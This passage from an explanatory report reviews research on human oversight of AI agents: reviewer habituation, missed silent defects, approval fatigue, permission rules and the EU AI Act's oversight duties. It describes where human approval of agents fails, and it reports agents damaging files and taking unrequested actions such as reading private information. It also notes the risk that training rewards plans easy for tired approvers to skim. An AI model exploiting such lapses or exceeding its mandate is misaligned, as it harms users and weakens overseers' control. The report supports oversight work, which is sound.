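Habits may also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

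Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That is weak evidence for habit, since better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been correct.

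A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a shift in approvals, which rose at a roughly constant rate over months. It did not find the decline in the language of comments that its hypothesis might predict. The vigilance decrement flattens within an hour, so the rise in approvals probably comes from a different process.

### Checking finished work

People can also miss errors even when they have time to check and errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two visibly failed a test, and two passed the test but had a silent defect that broke a requirement.

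People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. A third of the tasks contained one, so rarity doesn't explain the misses. People also kept checking, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required test. But their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in 5 of those they misread it.

In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a bill. The error would show up if someone entered a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not if they reran the supplied example.

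People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 percent). After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent, but their average confidence on these tasks only fell from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone saw their results. The 39 percent figure also depends on the defects chosen, because success ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks.

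Seeing the agent fail may make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success can restore complacency.

### Whether overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself makes people worse at it:

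1. Approving an agent's actions well takes attention, judgment and knowledge of the task.
2. People who hand work to automation for a long time use these abilities less, and the abilities weaken.
3. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually the person who handed it the work.
4. The longer people oversee agents, the less able they therefore become to do it.

The second step combines fatigue during a session with a loss of skill over months. Breaks can relieve fatigue, but keeping a skill requires regular practice without the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. Their evidence for lost skill comes largely from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. In the experiment with silent defects, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at finding the defects, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample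 of 36.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate search results, whereas they must authorize an agent's actions while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Participants in the defect experiment improved in the second round, which gives the objection some support, but they had just seen their mistakes. Most people who approve a harmful action don't get feedback that quickly.

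Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, training will reward plans that a tired person finds easy to skim and approve. This is a plausible risk rather than an observed effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* supports one part of the argument, that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

### Asking for fewer approvals

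The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment to the depot's 600 requests. It assumes that careful reading catches 77 percent of dangerous requests, which is the watcher's hit rate at the start of a watch, and that 5 of the 6 dangerous requests are among the 30 that could do the most damage.

| Arrangement | Requests the person reads or clicks through | Dangerous requests stopped (of 6) |
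|---|---|---|
| Person approves every request | 600 | 0.8 |
| Person carefully reads a random tenth | 60 | 0.5 |
| Person carefully reads the 30 riskiest | 30 | 3.9 |
| Automated check alone | 0 | 5.3 |
| Automated check, then approval of the rest | Nearly 600 | 5.4 |

Random sampling is a poor way to stop dangerous requests because the person never sees most of them, but it is better for estimating how often the agent makes bad requests. To test the approver, the depot can plant dangerous requests by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did.

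Having a person review only the riskiest requests is more promising, provided the depot can identify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The depot could review corrected addresses in a batch at the end of the day, but someone should approve a large refund before it is paid. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with the automated check on.

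People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. The difference doesn't prove that they notice more dangers in plans, since they may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach. Larger decisions are also harder to check. An approver who reviews a whole day's changes has fewer chances to click without thinking but, like the people who missed silent defects, may not know what to test.

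Each approval request should also explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script contains. Because the analysis covered only cases where damage occurred, it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

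Setting limits in advance could avoid many approval requests, but people often leave the decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for.

- People who approved every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions.
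- People who used an automated screen, which asked them about ten actions including all seven unrequested ones, blocked 53.9 percent.
- People who set rules in advance blocked about 40 percent (97 of 245).

The rules did little because people set 81 percent of them to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the group with rules. Unrequested actions were also far more common than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and often milder, which may explain why people blocked a larger share of them.

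The screen raised the share of approval requests that involved unrequested actions from 39 to 70 percent. That should have made people more willing to refuse, but they blocked no more than people who saw every action. Ten requests may be too few for people to learn how common unrequested actions are.

A rule that an agent may never take a certain kind of action works without anyone's attention, and it blocks the least useful work when the agent has no legitimate need for that action. In Yan's simulation, every time the agent tried to read private information, no one had asked it to, yet only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for it. People can also make permissions too broad. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules allowed almost any command.

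The depot should therefore not leave these limits to whoever is trying to finish the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent not benefit when its output is approved.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification or for screening job applicants. An agent that corrects parcel records would usually fall outside this duty. Under the Act's oversight article, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

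- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

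These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

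Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It also doesn't limit how long someone may oversee a system, unlike the EU's 20-minute rule for airport screeners. Knowing about overreliance may help less than the article implies, since the people who missed silent defects stayed confident even after seeing their results.
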